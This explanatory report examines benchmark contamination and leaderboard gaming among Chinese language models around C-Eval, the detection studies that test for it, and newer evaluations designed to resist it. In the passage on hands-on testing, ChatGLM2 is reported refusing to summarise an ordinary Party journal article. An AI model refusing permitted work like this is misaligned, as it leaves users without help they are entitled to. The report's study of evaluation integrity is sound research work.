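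In the February 2025 version of the study, which covers 35 open models, Alibaba's Qwen family ranked highest for suspected leakage on C-Eval and on CMB, a Chinese medical exam. On CMB, the published order was the most probable for 42% of the questions given to Qwen2-72B. GLM4-9B and MiniCPM3-4B, the lowest-risk models on C-Eval, CMMLU and MMLU, were also Chinese.

On CMMLU, the published order of the answer options was the most probable one only about 4% of the time, as expected from chance. This is evidence against repeated training on CMMLU's public files, which list the options in that order. The Qwen models stood out on CMMLU only when Ni and colleagues looked for any unusually probable order, whether or not it was the published one.

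That version of the test is much less reliable. Ni and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on 500 CMMLU questions and tried to tell them apart from 500 others. After one pass, they were right about half the time, no better than chance. Checking for the published order gave the right answer 60% of the time after one pass and 97% after five. A question that occurs once in the training data will therefore usually go undetected.

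False alarms are a problem too. In a similar trial with Llama 2 and MMLU, the published order of the answer options was the most probable for about a fifth of the questions that Ni and colleagues hadn't used for training, rather than the 4% expected by chance. Llama 2 may have seen those questions before, or the published order may be the natural one, as when the options are dates from earliest to latest.

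The Qwen models at the top of the list belong to the Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 series, which Alibaba released in 2024, so their results are weak evidence about models from the hundred-model war.

### Rewording or removing the question

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, tested six Chinese chat models from 2023. They used M3KE, a collection of 20,477 Chinese exam questions similar to those in C-Eval. They removed the question and left only the options, shuffled the options, or had GPT-4 reword the question. These are some of the results for social science, in per cent:

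| Model | Original | Question removed | Options shuffled | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 61.2 | 30.5 | 56.9 | 42.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59.9 | 27.8 | 54.1 | 33.5 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 57.2 | 28.4 | 55.9 | 39.7 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 36.5 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 33.1 |

The evidence is mixed. When given the answer options without the question, the models scored only a little above chance, so they hadn't simply memorised which answer went with each set of options. But Baichuan2-7B scored 26 points lower when the questions were reworded, which suggests that it relied on the original wording. ChatGLM-6B's score fell only a little, but it was low to begin with. GPT-4 reworded the questions and may have dropped or changed important details, which could also have lowered the scores. Liu and colleagues tested no Western model for comparison.

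The study is also relevant to the jump in C-Eval scores from ChatGLM-6B to its successor. When Liu and colleagues gave the models part of a question, newer versions of ChatGLM completed more of the original text than older ones. M3KE came out after ChatGLM-6B but before ChatGLM2-6B, so it could have been in the newer models' training data. Yet when Liu and colleagues trained ChatGLM-6B on all of M3KE, it still scored somewhat below its successors overall. Memorised questions may therefore not fully explain the jump, although heavier training would probably have raised ChatGLM-6B's score further.

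Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, also removed the questions but got a very different result. They tested 17 models before chat training, because chat models may learn to refuse a prompt with no question in it. Qwen2-72B chose the right answer for 53.2% of C-Eval's public questions, 43.9% of CMMLU's and 48.8% of MMLU's. Western models also scored above chance, and Llama 3 did much better in English than in Chinese.

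Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models weren't just favouring a particular letter. When Cao and colleagues replaced each question's wrong options with those from other questions, Qwen2-72B's score on C-Eval fell to 32.5%. They took this as a sign that the model had memorised the original combinations.

They then trained Llama 3 8B on the questions from 15 CMMLU subjects. Its accuracy without the question rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% in 15 others. This shows that contamination can cause the effect, but doesn't prove it did in Qwen2-72B. A strong model can sometimes work out the question from its four options, and replacing three of them would remove those clues as well.

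In a further test, Cao and colleagues removed every question that any of the 17 models could repeatedly answer without seeing it. Qwen2-72B's score on CMMLU fell by 4.9 points to 82.6%, the smallest drop of any model, so most of its high score didn't depend on the suspicious questions.

Cao and colleagues compared their method with Ni and colleagues'. They trained Llama 2 on 5,000 questions from one English benchmark, then mixed those with 5,000 from another that it had not been trained on. Ni and colleagues' method, which looks for the published order, found only 4% of the leaked questions. Cao and colleagues' method found 85%, but about a quarter of the questions it flagged were clean. Because the leaked and clean questions came from different benchmarks, it may partly have been detecting differences between the benchmarks. Still, such a large disagreement between the methods is a good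 reason not to treat any ranking of models suspected of training on test questions as settled.

### Intent and closed models

These tests can give evidence that a model has seen a text or something very similar, but they can't show why. Aquila2-34B's loss on GSM8K would have been just as low if somebody had added the test problems on purpose. Distinguishing an oversight from cheating would require a witness or records of how the developer chose its data.

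Most of the tests also require the probability a model gives each token, which is often unavailable for closed models. Checking exact continuations requires only the model's output, but misses problems that were in the training data in a different format. None of these studies tested the large version of ChatGLM2 or SenseChat, which ranked first and third on C-Eval in July. Even when the public can download a model, testing it can't establish how the developer produced the answers it uploaded to C-Eval, because the developer might have used a different version.

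## Who criticised the leaderboards, and did readers stop trusting the scores?

The researchers who built the tests were among the first to point out their limits. Huang and colleagues called C-Eval "far from perfect" because it didn't cover safety, bias, robustness or the ability to work with other software. They had designed it to help developers find and fix a model's weaknesses, which developers can do without publishing a score. The C-Eval project page gives much the same purpose.

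Huang and colleagues mostly treated contamination as an accident. They kept the test answers private because developers might "unconsciously" collect the questions along with other web pages. That reasoning doesn't cover developers who deliberately try to raise their rank. The July 2023 copy of the ranking, *Leaderboard*, invites developers to submit results at any time but has no warning about self-submitted scores. The CMMLU team did more in December 2023, when it began checking unreleased models for contamination.

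In July 2023, *SuperCLUE* (2023), which introduced a rival Chinese benchmark, questioned the use of multiple-choice exams to rank models. It compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and with users' votes, and found that multiple-choice accuracy alone was a poor guide to which answers people preferred. It describes ratings from real users as the most authoritative measure of a model. The researchers were promoting their own product, but their criticism applies even to models that were not trained on the test questions.

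### Rankings that disagreed with C-Eval

Other tests soon gave readers reason to doubt the C-Eval ranking. In 2023 Xinhua Institute, a think tank affiliated with China's state news agency, ranked Baidu's Ernie Bot first among the Chinese chatbots it tested, ahead of those from Alibaba, iFlytek and SenseTime. Ernie Bot still came behind GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot tops Chinese large language model rankings*. That put SenseTime's SenseChat behind GPT-3.5 as well, although it had scored 66.1% on C-Eval, nearly 12 points above ChatGPT.

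This doesn't show that SenseTime cheated, because the two tests measured different things and Xinhua Institute may have used a different version of SenseChat. But it suggests that readers could learn little from a C-Eval score about how well a model worked in general use. Xinhua Institute, a state-affiliated think tank, also had no obvious reason to favour American models.

Tsinghua University's SuperBench is a similar case. Tsinghua had developed ChatGLM2 with Zhipu AI, and that model had outscored GPT-4 on C-Eval in June 2023. In April 2024 SuperBench, which tested 14 models, ranked Ernie Bot 4.0 and Zhipu's newer GLM-4 highest among the Chinese models but behind the best foreign models overall, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu and Zhipu AI’s large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*. The Chinese models did better on Chinese-language tasks. This fits ChatGLM2's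 C-Eval results, where its lead over GPT-4 came from the humanities and social sciences.

### Trying the chatbots by hand

L-Squared and Zhang tested three Chinese models themselves in November 2023 for ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter on Chinese technology. *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test* compared Ernie 4.0, ChatGLM2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi with GPT-4 on five kinds of office work: editing English, planning, summarising, writing Chinese and finding information online. They used two prompts for each kind.

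ChatGLM2 made mistakes that a multiple-choice exam wouldn't reveal. It suggested blog topics on climate change, but when L-Squared and Zhang asked for an outline of the first topic, it wrote about AI in education. None of the web links it gave worked. It also refused to summarise an article from the Communist Party's theory journal, possibly because the text mentioned Xi Jinping.

L-Squared and Zhang found that Kimi did much better, coming close to GPT-4 on most of the office tasks, though it was weaker at editing English. Despite their doubts about Chinese rankings, they concluded that the gap between Chinese and American models might be smaller than the "years" that some American analysts had claimed. They described their method as "far from rigorous", and their ten prompts were too few to rank models precisely.

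They were also sceptical of SuperCLUE, which had placed Ernie ahead of GPT-4 in one category in November. The ranking didn't match their experience, and they cited a Chinese media article that complained about SuperCLUE's lack of transparency. They wrote that most Chinese users chose a model by "vibes" rather than by its rank. They gave no survey data for this, but if they were right, many ordinary users had never relied on the leaderboards.

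### The forum reaction to Kunlun's report

Foreign developers learned of the contamination evidence quickly. On 31 October 2023, somebody posted a summary of Kunlun's report on an English-language forum for people who run open models on their own computers, and pointed out how high some Chinese models' GSM8K scores were. In Alibaba's own comparison, Qwen-14B scored 61.3%, about twice the 29.6% of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2. Even Qwen-7B, at 51.7%, beat a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama that Meta had specialised for programming.

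The post also linked Kunlun's findings to a recent paper in which researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton warned of "cramming for the leaderboard", or training a model on material similar to the test. The post ended with a joke that training on the test set is all you need.

This summary blurred the difference between a leaked test and permitted practice. It described several models as possibly overfitted and affected by leaked test data, but Kunlun's figures were clear evidence of a leak only for Aquila2-34B. A reader could easily have concluded that all of them had been trained on the test answers.

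The leak doesn't seem to have attracted much attention. A surviving copy of the thread has six replies, none of which discussed the leak. One person asked what hardware the new model needed, another had a "sketchy feeling" about it, and a third replied that the files looked normal. The others asked about Taiwan's status or said they had asked the model about it. Zhou and colleagues published their warning about benchmark cheating three days later, and BAAI admitted its GSM8K leak on 16 November.

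### What the critics said in China, and what developers could answer

Apart from researchers, few Chinese critics are on record by name, and the complaints are mostly anonymous or second-hand, like the media article about SuperCLUE. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) mentions a Chinese forum where C-Eval was described as easy to cheat and useful only for publicity. According to this account, companies advertised their C-Eval scores but relied on private tests to find out how good their models were. That is plausible, since a developer gains nothing by fooling itself, but we can't tell from an anonymous claim how common the practice was.

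China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, raised a different objection, that C-Eval and CMMLU reward politically correct answers as well as knowledge. In one question, the correct answer for the only source of Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy is authorisation by the central government. However, Huang and colleagues' results don't suggest that models needed political training to do well. China Media Project notes that ChatGPT beat a model from Tsinghua and Zhipu in the subjects on Party ideology.

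According to the same article, the tests for a model DeepSeek released in December 2024 included a logic question about Taiwanese independence that came from a mock civil service exam more than 12 years earlier. A question can spread to many web pages in that time, so a developer could easily collect it by accident.

Developers could fairly answer some of the suspicion. Nothing prohibited training on exercises or on GSM8K's training set, and Kunlun openly described training on exercises. BAAI said its leak was an oversight and withdrew the affected scores. But these answers concern particular datasets and don't explain how a closed model earned its rank on C-Eval.

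A company that refused to train its model on exam exercises would also have risked a lower rank. In the July copy of C-Eval's *Leaderboard*, the models in sixth to fifteenth place were within 5.1 points of one another. Kunlun had raised the score of an early version of its model by more than 22 points with a short period of training on exercises. A far smaller gain could have moved a developer from the middle of the list to just below the leaders, and a developer that abstained could have fallen just as far without its model getting any worse. This gave honest companies a reason to train on exam material too, especially if they believed their rivals were already doing so.

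### Tests that are harder to prepare for

Researchers responded by changing the tests. In August 2023 *CLEVA* used a large amount of newly written or collected material and drew a different sample of questions for each round of its leaderboard, so a developer that memorised one round's questions would gain little in the next. It tested 23 Chinese models this way.

In January 2024 the University of Hong Kong's business school published a ranking based on its own questions and human judges. It produced a second ranking using a version of GPT-3.5 that it had trained to pick the better of two models' answers. The school converted these choices into Elo ratings, a chess system that gives players more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Open-ended answers are harder to memorise than multiple-choice letters, but their scores depend on the judge's taste, and a model used as a judge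 may favour a certain style.

OpenCompass, a widely used Chinese evaluation toolkit, added checks for contamination. These checks help testers spot suspicious results, but they have the same weaknesses as the detection methods they use. Testers can avoid the need for detection by using new questions. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) uses each year's new college entrance exam, which models released before the exam can't have seen.

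Its results suggest that leaks were only part of the problem. The last questions in a gaokao paper are meant to be much harder than the first, but the models scored about the same on both, which would be very unusual for a student. Even without leaks, an exam score may therefore mislead readers who assume that a model with a student's mark has the student's abilities.

*C2LEVA* (2025), a bilingual successor to CLEVA, renews its questions automatically and protects its data on release. It covers 22 tasks and tests 15 open and closed models. Automatic renewal matters because writing a new exam by hand is slow, and a benchmark without new questions will eventually have the same problem as C-Eval.

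### LLMEval-Fair

The longest-running of these projects comes from LLMEval, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai. Its study *LLMEval-Fair* followed nearly 50 models over 30 months, from 2023 to 2025, and was accepted in 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The researchers usually tested a model within a week of its release. LLMEval said in its announcement that "leaderboard hacking" on public tests was one reason for the project.

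The group collected about 220,000 questions from university homework, course exams and graduate entrance exams. Unlike most of C-Eval's sources, these weren't public. According to a copy of the *LLMEval-Fair* project description, models have to write their answers instead of picking a letter. The questions include calculations, short answers and essays.

Each model gets a random sample of 1,000 questions, and the group avoids giving the same questions twice to models from one institution. This matters for closed models, because the developer runs the model and can record every question that a tester sends. Suppose that several developers pooled the questions from ten tests and trained on the correct answers. They would have at most 10,000 of the 220,000 questions, or about 4.5% of what a new sample is likely to contain. By the formula for memorised answers, a model that would otherwise score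 60% would gain

0.045 × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 points. On a fixed test, the same effort could bring the score close to 100%.

A small sample gives a less precise score. With 1,000 questions marked right or wrong, chance moves a score of around 60% by about 1.5 points either way, compared with 0.4 on C-Eval's full test. The group therefore ranks each model relative to the others in the same session, and reports that the choice of questions then makes almost no difference. But another language model marks the answers, and relative ranking can't remove any bias in its marking.

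The study found that the best models' scores levelled off on questions that mainly require memorised knowledge. It also found signs of contamination that fixed tests had not revealed. These findings support the critics' general complaint about public exams, but most of the models tested are newer than the hundred-model war, so the study can't show what happened to particular scores in 2023.

The project description also says that the full dataset is now public. If this includes the whole question bank, developers can now train on it, deliberately or by accident. The results up to 2025 would still be valid, but later tests would need new questions.

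### How the scores are used now

Developers kept using the old exams. China Media Project found in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba, 01.AI and Tencent all claimed scores in the 80s or 90s on C-Eval and CMMLU, and by 2026 the highest listed C-Eval score was 93.3%. A model with that score would miss only about 830 of the 12,342 test questions, which leaves little room to show that one model is better than another. C-Eval is still useful for identifying models that are weak in Chinese.

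Some analysts treat the scores cautiously. China Media Project was unsure how much influence C-Eval and CMMLU had among Chinese developers, and thought that rankings from companies such as Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, mattered far more. But it didn't tie its doubts to any particular score from 2023. Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, however, treats an October 2024 report from SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking, as a useful guide to trends. SuperCLUE found that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with the best Western ones since May 2023, before OpenAI's o1-preview widened it again to about 8%.

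Later independent tests were more favourable to Chinese models, but not in every area. *大语言模型推理能力榜*, a 2025 ranking of reasoning in Chinese by Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, placed ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro first overall and GPT-5, in its automatic mode, second. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were also near the top. American models led overall when Jiang and colleagues tested more than 30 models on problems with images and on olympiad questions. Chinese models did well on the image problems but were further behind on the olympiad questions.

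Users around the world have also widely adopted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). Price and availability probably explain part of this, but users can also try these models on their own work before relying on them. Few readers of a C-Eval ranking could do that with the closed models near the top in July 2023.
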